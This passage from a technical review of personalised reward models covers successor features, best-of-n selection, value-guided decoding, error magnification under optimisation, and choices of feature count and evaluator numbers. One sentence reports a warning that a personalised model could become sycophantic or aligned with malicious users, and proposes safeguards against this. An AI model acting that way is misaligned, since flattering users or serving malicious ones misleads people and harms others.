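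The scale of the rewards mattered. In the maze, VPL worked better when it converted each score into an average probability of winning against 1,000 sampled situations than when it left the rewards alone or divided them by their maximum. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked extremely badly, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to biased estimates. One likely reason is that comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The mean can therefore be close to zero, which makes the divided rewards huge, or negative, which reverses the user's preferences.

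A conditioned policy has to store the right behaviour for every user in one network. For more than five users, Poddar and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 256 units to four layers of 1,024, which gave it 48 times as many connections between hidden layers.

The policy may also have had little training near the parameters of someone with unusual preferences, so it could perform poorly for them even if their reward estimate is accurate. Suppose the prior is a standard normal and training uses one draw for each of 5,000 trajectories, the number in the box task. On average, only about seven draws will be more than three standard deviations above the mean in a given dimension. Combinations of less extreme values can be even rarer. About one draw in 40 is more than one standard deviation above the mean in both of two given dimensions, but only one in 2.5 million is that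 high in all of eight given dimensions.

Developers can reduce this problem by sampling unusual values more often than they occur in the population. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they can also ignore the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles the value of every policy and doesn't change which is best. The overall size does matter for language models trained with a penalty for straying from the original model, because larger weights then lead to larger changes.

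### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach: they keep a library of policies and quickly work out how useful each one is to a new person. For a policy π, the successor features are the expected totals of each reward feature over time:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow π]

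Here φ₁ is the list of feature scores at the first step, φ₂ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If a person's reward at each step is w · φ, the weights are the same in every term and factor out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Q^π is the total reward that this person can expect from the policy. The successor features describe what the policy does. Only the weights depend on what the person wants, so evaluating an old policy for a new person takes one multiplication per feature. VPL doesn't allow this shortcut because its decoder is nonlinear, so z can't be factored out of the reward as a set of weights.

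Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn the successor features ψ because ψ follows the same relation they use to learn values, with features in place of rewards. The successor features for an action equal the features of that step plus γ times the successor features from the next situation onwards.

Generalised policy improvement then combines the stored policies. In each situation, the system chooses the action with the highest value under any of them:

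π(s) = argmax_a max_i w · ψ^{π_i}(s, a)

Suppose a household robot has two stored policies, one for putting away dishes and one for picking up toys. The table gives the successor features (dishes, toys) for three first moves, followed by their value to a new person who weights both equally (1, 1).

| First move | Then follow the dish policy | Then follow the toy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (10, 0) → 10 | (3, 6) → 9 |
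| Hallway | (9, 3) → 12 | (2, 7) → 9 |
| Playroom | (6, 2) → 8 | (0, 8) → 8 |

The dish policy would start in the kitchen, which is worth 10 to this person, and the toy policy would start in the playroom, which is worth 8. The combined policy starts in the hallway, which is worth at least 12, although neither stored policy would go there first. The combined policy repeats the calculation after every move, so it can switch between stored policies.

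Barreto and Dabney's team prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a loss due to approximation. If none of the stored values is wrong by more than ε, then

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 200 times the error. The combined policy is also compared only with the stored policies, so it may suit the new person badly if all of them do.

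A second theorem covers new tasks that resemble one the system has already learned. Suppose, for simplicity, that feature vectors have length at most 1 and two people's weights are a distance δ apart. Their rewards then differ by at most δ at each step, so the total value of any policy differs between them by at most δ/(1 − γ). A person who uses the other's best policy therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) compared with using their own. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss could be as large as 10, the total value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step. The guarantee is therefore of little use to people whose weights are far from those of anyone the library was built for. The same formula limits the loss from misestimating a person's weights, with δ as the size of the error.

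Two later papers extend the method. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that the method keeps some guarantee even when no weighted sum of the features exactly equals the new reward. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) addresses which policies to store and interprets each weight as a "preference" for its feature.

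The 2016 method clearly outperformed alternatives in a series of navigation tasks and in controlling a simulated robot arm, but it learned the weights from numerical rewards rather than human comparisons. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto and colleagues say that compatibility with such methods is perhaps the main reason to use linear reward features. They didn't test successor features on a language model, where they could require considerable computation. With 32 features and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each stored policy would need about a million successor-feature values for every token it generates.

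### Selecting from several responses

The simplest way to adapt a language model's behaviour is to leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. In best-of-n, the system generates n responses, scores them with the person's reward and shows the one with the highest score. The responses and their feature scores don't depend on the person, so the only step specific to the person is a weighted sum of those feature scores.

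Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 new users from their simulation with 13 text properties. For every test prompt, they generated 40 responses, 20 from each of two Gemma 2 models. They used 30 comparisons to adapt a 32-feature reward model to each user. The adapted model and the pooled model each selected one of the 40 responses, and the user's true preferences determined which was better or whether they tied.

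The adapted model won more often than the pooled model, and its share of wins grew as n increased towards 40. Part of this growth is automatic, because both models select the same response when n is 1, making every comparison a tie, and ties become less common as n increases. The responses came from a different distribution than the training data, so the result suggests that the features work on somewhat unfamiliar text. The test doesn't measure how close the selected response came to the user's favourite among the 40.

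### Steering a language model as it writes

Best-of-n wastes most of what it generates, and it can't produce a response that the model would almost never write. Value-guided decoding changes the probability of each token as the model writes:

P(token) ∝ P₀(token) · exp(w · ψ(token) / β)

P₀ is the model's usual probability for a token, and β controls how strongly the system steers. The features score a finished response, so ψ(token) contains the response's expected feature scores if the model adds this token and then continues as usual. These expected scores are the original model's successor features. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their expected rewards for this person are 1 and 2. With β = 1, steering changes the probabilities to 36% and 64%.

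Shenfeld and colleagues used both techniques with their factorised reward. On Attributes, they applied best-of-n to responses from a GPT-4 model. On PRISM, they steered a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model using value-augmented sampling, a form of value-guided decoding. The steered responses beat unsteered ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a new user and 80.2% after ten. Compared with a pooled reward, personalisation raised the win rate by around 10 percentage points on PRISM and by more than 25 on Attributes.

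Language models played the users and judged these responses. Bose and colleagues explain that such results are hard to check because a dataset of past choices contains no judgements of newly generated responses, and automated judges tend to favour majority tastes. Asking the judge to play a particular user may reduce this bias, but it doesn't replace that user's own opinion.

Another approach is to train one language model on each reward feature and combine the models for each person. Bose and colleagues propose this for LoRe, citing earlier work that used predefined rewards. It fits LoRe well because each person's weights sum to one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model P₀ ideally produces, for feature k, a model

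P_k(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(φ_k(y) / β)

Raising each model's probability to the power w_k and multiplying the results gives

P₁(y)^w₁ · P₂(y)^w₂ · … ∝ P₀(y) · exp(w · φ(y) / β)

This is exactly the model that ideal training on the person's own reward would produce. In practice, a system combines probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole responses, and it has to run all the models at once. Averaging the models' parameters instead requires running only one merged network per person, but the formula doesn't guarantee that this network will behave as intended. Negative weights, which PReF allows, are also a problem because they require dividing by a model's probabilities, some of which are close to zero.

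### How optimisation magnifies errors

A small error in someone's weights may hardly affect predictions about ordinary pairs of responses. It matters more once the system searches for responses with extreme scores. Suppose the candidates' feature scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, selecting the best of 40 raises the person's true score by

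2.16 · ‖w‖ · cos θ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector, θ is the angle between the true and estimated weights, and 2.16 is the expected maximum of 40 draws from a standard normal. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the estimate is (1, 1), the true score rises by 1.53 instead of the 2.16 that the true weights would give. The estimated weights predict a gain of 3.05, twice the real one.

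If the angle is more than 90 degrees, more candidates make the result worse. In the earlier example population, the average weight on length is 1.2 but a 20% minority has a weight of −2. Before asking any questions, the system gives everyone the average weight. A randomly chosen response is worth 0 on average to someone in the minority, but the one the system ranks highest out of 40 is worth −4.3 because it is very long. This person would be better off with no optimisation until the system had a few of their answers.

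Weights that predict a person's choices well can still fail at extremes. Suppose someone's ideal answer is 300 words long, but they compared only shorter answers and chose the longer one each time. Their estimated weight on length is then positive. If candidates are equally likely to have any length from 100 to 400 words, the longest of two averages 300 words, but the longest of 40 averages 393. Barreto and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem because their simulated users always preferred more of a property they liked.

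Developers can limit the damage by considering fewer candidates or by using a larger β in value-guided decoding. Neither helps if the person's answers favour something harmful. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or aligned with malicious users, and suggest that developers specify topics on which it shouldn't be personalised. With a factorised reward, developers could also add a safety feature and give it the same weight for everyone.

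### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The posterior contains more information than a single best guess, but the system doesn't always need it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward over the posterior is the same as the reward at the posterior mean:

E[w · φ] = E[w] · φ

A system that maximises expected reward can therefore ignore the variance, though a more cautious system might take it into account. In the worked example about detail and warmth, after one answer the weight on warmth had a mean of 0.52 and a variance of 0.56, while the weight on detail still had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Suppose the system must choose between a response with 2 points of warmth and one with 1 point of detail. Their expected rewards are 1.04 and 1.00, so a system that maximises expected reward would choose the warmer response. Their standard deviations are 1.50 and 0.50, so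 a system that subtracts one standard deviation from each expected reward would score them −0.46 and 0.50 and choose the detailed response.

This caution protects people from confident mistakes, but it also favours familiar behaviour. Someone with unusual tastes may have to answer more questions before the system does what they want.

Averages are less useful when the reward isn't linear in the preference parameters. VPL's policy acts on one value of z drawn from the posterior. If a person's answers leave two goals in a maze equally likely, a draw that picks one of them sends the robot to the right goal half the time. A policy trained on the average of the two rewards may reach neither, as happened with the pooled reward. But a new draw can change the robot's behaviour for no reason the person can see, so the system should keep the same draw for a whole task. Poddar and colleagues also suggest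 that a model could decline to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about the user.

### Asking again after the behaviour changes

The first answers are about responses from the original model. Once the system adapts, its responses may fall outside the range those answers covered. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with a single shared reward. When they collected all the comparisons before training the policy, some agents learned strange behaviour. In Pong, for example, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour as it appears.

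After adapting to a personal reward, it is useful to ask the person whether they prefer the adapted response to an ordinary one. The two responses differ mostly in the direction of the estimated weights, where optimisation magnifies errors. If the system estimates an 88% chance that the person will choose the adapted response, three rejections in a row should happen only about once in 600 cases, so they would be strong evidence that the weights are wrong or that the system has optimised the reward too far.

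Methods that refit the weights can add the new answers to the old ones. An encoder may need further training before it can use them, because it was not trained on comparisons that involve adapted responses. Poddar and colleagues give future work the goal of learning from preferences expressed naturally in conversation instead of from a fixed list of questions.

The system should also keep showing some responses that its current estimate doesn't favour. If it wrongly estimates that someone likes warm responses and then shows only warm ones, their later choices will reveal little about warmth, and the error could persist however many questions they answer.

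## How many dimensions, evaluators and questions

A system's developer has to choose how many preference parameters to give each person, how many evaluators to recruit and how many questions to ask, and the best value for each depends on the others. More parameters describe people more fully, but learning the corresponding features takes more evaluators, and estimating a new person's parameters takes more questions.

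### Two sources of error

A new person's estimated reward can be wrong for two reasons. The model may have no parameter for something that person cares about, or it may have the parameter and estimate it badly. Suppose people's tastes vary independently along several dimensions and the model leaves some of them out. The system can then only treat everyone as average on the omitted dimensions, so the mean squared error there equals the population variance. Altogether,

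total error = population variance of the omitted weights + error variance of the estimated weights

Suppose people differ along five dimensions, with population variances of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each question adds 0.2 to the information about each weight, given by that weight's diagonal entry in the curvature matrix H. Without a prior, each estimated weight has an error variance of 1/(0.2n) after n questions, which is 0.5 after ten questions and 0.125 after 40.

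| Dimensions in the model | Omitted variation | Estimation error, 10 questions | Total, 10 questions | Total, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.75 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.63 |

With ten questions, three or four dimensions give the smallest error. A fifth makes the estimate worse, even though people do differ along it. With 40 questions, all five are worth including. A dimension is worth including once its population variance v exceeds the error variance of its estimate, which in this example happens after 5/v questions. The strongest dimension helps from the second question, and the weakest helps only after 20.

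A Gaussian prior with the correct variances does better than any of these models at ten questions. The error variance of each weight becomes 1/(1/v + 0.2n), which is 0.44 for the strongest dimension and 0.17 for the weakest. The total over all five dimensions is about 1.6, compared with 2.25 for the best model without a prior. Leaving a dimension out fixes its weight at the average, while including it without a prior means estimating the weight from the answers alone. With the prior, each estimate falls between these two, so shrinkage can replace a hard limit on the number of dimensions.

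The prior's variances have to be roughly right, though. If the developer wrongly assumes a variance of 4 for every dimension, the total error is 2.1, still slightly better than with a hard limit. If the developer assumes 0.25 instead, the error is 3.7, because the system hardly responds to people whose tastes are far from average.

The example overstates how much a few questions help, because predictable answers carry less information and the best-fitting weight may not be finite at first. Both problems are reasons to use fewer dimensions or a stronger prior. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each person, with no shared features, the models needed over 500 comparisons per person to reach full performance.

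### An experiment with simulated people

Barreto and colleagues varied the number of features, evaluators and answers in their simulation with 13 text properties. They took prompts and response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs, and replaced the original preferences with those of simulated people.

A program can compute all 13 properties exactly. Three measure the length of the response, of its average sentence and of its average word. Seven measure the share of the text made up of vowels, punctuation, alliteration, adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns. The last three count the words in the response that are synonyms, antonyms or exact repeats of words in the prompt. The researchers scaled each property to between 0 and 1 and subtracted its median.

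Each simulated person gives every property a weight of +1 or −1, which allows 8,192 different people. A person always chooses the response with the higher weighted sum and never makes mistakes. A single number p sets the chance that someone likes any given property. At p = 0.5, tastes are coin tosses, and a pooled model has no majority taste to learn. At the usual setting of 0.7, two random people agree about a given property 58% of the time. The experiment then ran as follows:

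1. Draw 60 evaluators at random.
2. Train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with 32 reward features for 6,000 steps of 32 comparisons. Each time a pair comes up, pick a random evaluator to judge it.
3. Freeze the features and draw 500 new people.
4. Fit each new person's weights to their choices on a few randomly drawn training pairs.
5. Test the fitted weights on about 100 other comparisons per person.

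The model never had access to the 13 properties. The table shows its average accuracy for new people over five runs.

| Answers per new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model scored 62.6% without any answers from the individual, so personalising with five answers or fewer made predictions worse. This is the same kind of estimation error as in the invented example, because the system had to estimate 32 weights from five answers without a prior distribution over people. The average person in this population has a weight of 0.4 on every property, so a prior centred on that average should start close to the pooled model's accuracy and improve with more answers.

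Barreto and colleagues attribute the weak start to the many combinations of 13 tastes that fit the same few answers. That doesn't explain why accuracy rises by only four points between one and five answers but by 12 between five and ten. The result for 30 answers is also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of nearly eight points either way.

Accuracy rises by only 1.3 points from 50 answers to 90. The simulated people are perfectly consistent, so a model with the right features and enough answers could approach 100%. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the features, which the model inferred from choices and which may represent some properties badly. The researchers expected synonyms and antonyms to be the hardest to learn, because they depend on the meaning of words.

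A design from Park and colleagues, which also trains a small neural network while it adapts, did much worse. After ten answers it scored 55.4% with three layers and 52.4% with five. Neither version reached 58% even with 100 answers per person, so having too few answers can't be the only reason they did badly.

Accuracy for new people improved as the number of evaluators rose from 20 to 100. The researchers trained for longer when there were more evaluators, to keep the number of comparisons per evaluator roughly constant, so the largest group supplied about five times as many comparisons as the smallest. Adding evaluators and data together therefore helped, but this result doesn't show whether it is better to collect a fixed number of comparisons from more people.

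A second experiment had far fewer evaluators. Published reward models stood in for people, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for the PersonalLLM dataset. Each model in turn served as the new person, with the others as evaluators. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. After 50 answers, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. Training with seven or nine evaluators can reveal at most seven or nine dimensions of taste, so this test provides little evidence about how the method handles a population with varied tastes.

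### Two, six or thirty-two features

Researchers who have varied the number of features recommend very different values.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM with 40 answers per new person. Its ability to tell preferred responses from rejected ones improved as dimensions were added, up to about six, and only slightly after that. The singular values of the training matrix, which measure how much of the evaluators' choices each dimension accounts for, also level off at about six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that developers could look for this "elbow" in the singular values instead of training a model for every candidate number of dimensions.

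In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, only 13 properties determined people's choices, but the model needed about 32 features before its accuracy stopped depending on how much people disagreed. With 128 features, accuracy kept rising slightly as people gave more answers.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a good starting point for each person's feature weights. Going from one feature to two helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. In a related test on PRISM, replacing the weighted features with a single small network that adapts as a whole lowered accuracy for new people from 64.9% to 63.8%.

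The best number of features depends on the population and the data, so these results don't conflict. The simulated people had 13 independent tastes with the same variance (0.84 at the usual setting), so a model that drops any of them loses information. Language models played the people in PReF's version of PRISM, and they may have responded mainly to a few broad qualities in each profile. Cai and colleagues used comparisons from real people, and their method beat a pooled model by only about one percentage point on PRISM. If the data support so little personalisation, a third or fourth feature can add little.

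The amount of data differs just as much. Each evaluator in the simulation gave about 3,200 judgements. Cai and colleagues trained on half of PRISM's 1,287 eligible participants, who had about six conversations each, and held back half of those for testing. Their other dataset, summaries of Reddit posts, had only 20 training evaluators. In datasets this small, a weak dimension of taste may be impossible to learn even if it exists.

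The counts also don't measure the same thing. Accuracy depends only on the direction of a person's weights, not their size, and with two features that direction is a single angle. So Meta Reward Modeling with two features distinguishes people by one number, apart from how consistently they choose. The features also have to represent what everyone agrees on. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which builds on LoRe, separates shared preferences from those on which people differ and analyses each.

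Conversely, 32 learned features can represent fewer than 32 distinct tastes. If one feature captures alliteration imperfectly, the network may do better by combining three features that each capture it roughly. Thirteen features would be enough if training produced exactly the right ones, but training starts from a language model that has no information about these people, and extra features probably make the search easier.

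None of the three methods got noticeably worse with too many features, whereas the error in the invented example rose from 2.25 to 2.5. A likely reason is that all three constrain the weights. PReF penalises large weights, Meta Reward Modeling takes one small step from its learned starting point, and the reward-feature model adapts for a limited number of steps. Stopping early leaves weights with little supporting data near where they started, much as a prior would.

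PReF's elbow is a useful first guess, but it has two limitations. First, it depends on the amount of training data. In a matrix of 84 evaluators and 100 pairs filled with coin tosses, the largest singular value from noise alone would be about 9.6 after subtracting the average. A real difference between people can go undetected if its singular value is below that level. With four times as many evaluators and four times as many pairs, the noise level would double but the singular value of a real difference would quadruple, so the elbow could move. Second, the elbow doesn't reflect how many questions a new person will answer. In the invented example, the best number of dimensions differs between ten questions and 40, although the variances are the same.

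### Choosing the number with held-out people

A more direct way to choose is to imitate the conditions that the system will face:

1. Set aside some people completely, along with some of the prompts.
2. Train the shared features on everyone else, once for each candidate number of features and preferably with several random seeds.
3. Give each held-out person as many questions as real users will answer, and estimate their weights.
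4. Measure accuracy on their other comparisons, using the prompts that were set aside.
5. Choose the smallest number of features whose accuracy is about as good as the best.
6. Report the final accuracy on a separate group of people who played no part in the choice.

Shenfeld and colleagues split their data this way. New people answer questions about prompts from the training set, and the test then uses new prompts. If the test reused training prompts, a network could do well by remembering particular responses.

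Testing on known evaluators can lead to choosing the wrong number of evaluators or features. In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, adding evaluators tended to lower accuracy for existing evaluators, since one model had to fit more people, but raise it for new people. Testing on known evaluators also makes extra features look more useful than they are, because thousands of comparisons are enough to estimate weights that can't be estimated reliably from a new person's ten answers.

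The number of questions in step 3 matters for the same reason. A developer who tunes the system with 40 answers per person but asks real users only five questions may choose too many features. If users will answer different numbers of questions, the developer can repeat the test at each number, or include plenty of features and tune the strength of the prior instead of the number of features. The test should also include a pooled model, because the simulation shows that personalisation can do harm when people answer only a few questions.

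A small group of held-out people can't show which of two candidates with similar accuracy is better. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of ten points, the average over 50 people has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain from most extra features. Comparing every candidate on the same people helps, because someone who is hard to predict lowers all the scores. Cai and colleagues repeated their experiments on 20 random splits of people into known and new, which shows how much the result depends on who is in each group.

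Chen and colleagues also recommend using held-out data to choose the number of prototypes in PAL. In their simulations with diverse people, several prototypes predicted choices about seven points better than one. PAL identified the true number of prototypes more reliably when each evaluator answered more questions. So if a test favours few dimensions, people may be alike, or each evaluator may have answered too few questions to show how they differ.

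### A bound for a limited number of evaluators

Comparisons from the same evaluator are not independent, since they all reflect one person's tastes. A thousand comparisons from ten people therefore reveal less about the population than a thousand from a thousand people. Barreto and colleagues put a number on this. For m evaluators with n comparisons each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

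|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The true loss is the model's average loss over the whole population, and the training loss is its average over the comparisons collected. The other terms work as follows:

- g sets the confidence level. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is 3.7.
- V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person. Dividing it by n reflects that more answers from each evaluator average this variation out.
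- V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Nothing divides it by n, because extra answers from the same people reveal nothing about anyone else.
- m is the only term that can bring the whole bound down to zero.

The proof treats the model's average loss on each evaluator's comparisons as one observation. These averages are independent even though the comparisons aren't, and their variance is V_within/n + V_between. The formula then follows from Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities.

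Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons, V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the bound if both variances were zero.

| Evaluators | Comparisons each | Variance per evaluator | Bound | Bound with zero variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

Asking each evaluator fewer questions makes their average noisier, but the larger number of evaluators more than makes up for it. With ten evaluators, even unlimited comparisons would leave the bound at 0.27. Most of that comes from the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the variances. This part allows for the risk that the ten people include nobody from a small group for whom the model does very badly.

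The formula bounds the gap between training loss and true loss. If the bound is small, the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss in the population, but the model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every response a 50% chance has the same loss on every comparison, so its gap is zero even though it is useless for predicting preferences.

The scale of the loss is also easy to misread. Bernstein's inequality requires a limited range, so Barreto and colleagues cap the loss and divide it by the cap. With a cap of 10, for example, a model that always predicts 50% has a scaled loss of 0.069, or 0.69 on the original scale. A bound of 0.27 is therefore too loose to be useful, but a bound of 0.020, or 0.2 on the original scale, guarantees a lower loss than that model's.

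The formula also applies only to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound that replaces g with

g_α = ln(2|C_α| / δ)

Here |C_α| is the number of models needed to approximate, to within α, every model that training could have produced. More features and weights increase this number, so the bound is looser for more flexible models. The logarithm softens the effect, but the paper's general upper limit on |C_α| is enormous for text. The logarithm of that limit is proportional to the square of the number of possible responses, and the number of possible responses has thousands of digits.

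They also derive a tighter bound for a simple logistic regression that takes in the person, the prompt and both responses side by side. Taken literally, that model can't personalise, because it adds up separate contributions from its inputs. The person can affect how much the model favours whichever response comes first, but not how much length or warmth counts.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for new people under a simple version of PAL. With K prototypes, D numbers to describe each response, m evaluators and n answers from every person, the excess loss is at most about

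√((D² + DK²) / m) + √(K / n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here too, extra answers can't make up for too few evaluators, because n doesn't appear under the first square root. The other part is a new person's estimation error, and it grows with K: twice as many prototypes require twice as many answers for the same error. The numbers are again discouraging if we take them at face value. If D is 1,000, the evaluator part falls below 1 only with more than a million evaluators.

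### Dividing comparisons among evaluators

Barreto and colleagues conclude that, in theory, a developer with a fixed budget should collect one comparison from each of as many evaluators as possible, though they acknowledge that this isn't always feasible. It would also fail for a model with separate weights for each evaluator. With one comparison per evaluator, the model can fit every answer perfectly by giving each evaluator weights that point towards the response they chose. This works with almost any features, so the training loss doesn't favour good ones.

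The same problem arises with more comparisons. A model with 32 free weights per person can usually fit any 32 of that person's answers perfectly, so each evaluator should answer many more questions than there are features, unless a prior restricts the weights. Even with a prior, repeated answers are needed. If everyone answers once, the data show how popular each response is but not whether people who like detail also like warmth. Seeing that directly requires at least two answers from the same person.

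The bound does not account for this because it measures how well the training loss represents the population and takes the set of possible models as given. The experiment also did not follow the recommendation based on the bound, since 60 evaluators supplied about 3,200 judgements each.

PReF's starting step, by contrast, needs several people to judge the same pairs. Shared pairs also make disagreement easier to interpret. If two people judge different pairs, their answers may differ because of their tastes or because of the texts, and the model has to separate the two effects. But repeated judgments of the same pairs leave less of the budget for new texts, and the network needs varied texts to learn features that work on responses nobody has judged.

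| Experiment | Evaluators | Comparisons per evaluator | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, Attributes | 84 | 100 | 84 |
| PReF, PRISM | about 1,500 | about 75 | 50 |
| Reward-feature model, UltraFeedback | 60 | about 3,200 | about 3 |

The figures for PReF include the fifth of evaluators and pairs that the researchers set aside for testing. All of these judgements came from programs or language models, so human fatigue and hourly wages didn't limit how many could be collected.

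A developer could combine the two arrangements. Suppose 100 evaluators answer ten questions each, with five questions shared by everyone and five unique to each evaluator. The 1,000 comparisons cover 505 pairs of texts, and any two evaluators have five pairs in common. Sharing all ten questions would leave only ten pairs from which to learn the features, while sharing none would leave no direct measure of disagreement. Ten answers per evaluator would still be too few to estimate many weights without a prior.

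Recruiting people also costs money. If finding and instructing an evaluator costs as much as c comparisons, a standard result on sampling in two stages gives the number of comparisons per evaluator that makes the average loss most precise for a given budget:

n = √(c · V_within / V_between)

With the variances from the earlier example and c = 25, the best number of questions per evaluator is ten. It rises when recruitment is expensive or answers are noisy, and falls when people differ a lot. A factorised model needs at least this many, because it also has to estimate each evaluator's weights.

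The only evidence from real people on this choice is weak. Cai and colleagues trained on 20 evaluators from the Reddit dataset, with either 100 or 150 comparisons each. The extra comparisons raised accuracy for new people from 69.6% to 69.8% with one underlying reward model and from 69.0% to 69.5% with another. Both changes are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. They fit the idea that more answers from the same people soon stop helping, but nobody tested whether getting the same number of extra comparisons from ten more evaluators would have helped more.

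Accuracy also depends on who the evaluators are. In a further simulation, Barreto and colleagues kept the new people's chance of liking each property at 0.65 but drew the evaluators from populations where that chance was different. The mismatch lowered accuracy for the reward-feature model and much more for the pooled model, which did worst when the evaluators' chance of liking each property was close to 0.5. New people's answers can correct a wrong assumption about which tastes are common, but only if the evaluators differed enough for the model to learn the features. A developer who can recruit only a few more evaluators should therefore look for people unlike those already recruited.

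## Comparison with meta-learning and other ways to adapt

A system can adapt to a new person without an explicit prior over a few weights. It can briefly train a whole network on that person's answers, starting from parameters chosen to make brief training work well. It can also freeze the network and train a small add-on, or keep all parameters fixed and put the answers in the input. These methods differ in what they carry over from other people and in how much that still affects the result after the new person has answered many questions.

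### How MAML learns a starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, trains a model's starting parameters so that a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task. Cai and colleagues apply it to preferences by treating each person as a task. One round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a few evaluators and split each one's comparisons into a support set, used for adapting, and a query set, used for checking the result.
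2. Inner update: for each evaluator i, start from the shared parameters θ and take a gradient step on the support set, θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ; support).
3. Outer update: measure each adapted model's loss on that evaluator's query set, and change the starting point to reduce the total, θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i; query).

Here L_i is the usual loss on evaluator i's choices, and α and β are the learning rates. Pooled training optimizes θ itself to predict well on average, whereas MAML optimizes how well θ predicts after the inner update. The best starting point for MAML can therefore be one that predicts nobody's choices well, provided a single step from it gives parameters that fit each person closely.

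The outer update therefore has to take into account how the starting point affects the adapted model. With one weight w and one answer about a pair whose features differ by Δ, raising the starting point slightly raises the adapted weight by

1 − α σ′(wΔ) Δ²

times as much. If w = 0, Δ = 2 and α = 0.5, this factor is 0.5, so half of any change in the starting point survives the inner update. In a large network, the same calculation involves second derivatives of the loss and makes training expensive. With only a few weights per person, it costs almost nothing.

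### In what sense a starting point is a prior

In the worked example about detail and warmth, the person chose a response that was warmer by 2 points, and a Newton step moved the weight on warmth from 0 to 0.5. A MAML inner update from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 also moves the weight to 0.5.

This is because a Newton step multiplies the slope by the posterior variance, while a gradient step multiplies it by the learning rate. The starting point acts as the prior mean, and the learning rate acts as a guess at the uncertainty that will remain after the answers. Unlike the learning rate, the posterior variance shrinks with every answer. The table shows the estimated weight on warmth after different numbers of such questions.

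| Warmer response chosen | Peak of the posterior | One gradient step, losses summed | One gradient step, losses averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time out of 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 times out of 10 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 70 times out of 100 | 0.42 | 20.00 | 0.20 |

If the loss is summed over all answers, a step size that works for one answer is far too large for ten. It produces a weight of 2, which predicts that this person will choose the warmer response 98% of the time, when they chose it 70% of the time. If the loss is averaged instead, the estimate doesn't depend on the number of answers, and it never gets close to the person's actual weight of about 0.42.

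Taking more and smaller steps helps, but the number of steps then determines how much the starting point counts. Suppose the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature c. After k steps, gradient descent has covered the following fraction of the distance from the starting point to the best fit:

1 − (1 − αc)^k

A Gaussian prior with variance v would cover c / (c + 1/v) of the distance. With c = 1, five steps of size 0.1 cover 41% of the distance, about the same as a prior with variance 0.7. Fifty steps cover more than 99%, so the starting point hardly matters. For someone who always chose the warmer response, the weight keeps growing as long as training continues.

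A single learning rate also treats all directions alike, as PReF's penalty on large weights does. This matters less if the outer update also trains the features. As shown earlier by writing a person's weights as μ + Lz, suitable features can absorb the population's covariance, which makes equal steps in every direction appropriate. A learned starting point and learned features can then together serve the same purpose as a fitted Gaussian, at least when the system adapts from the same number of answers as in training.

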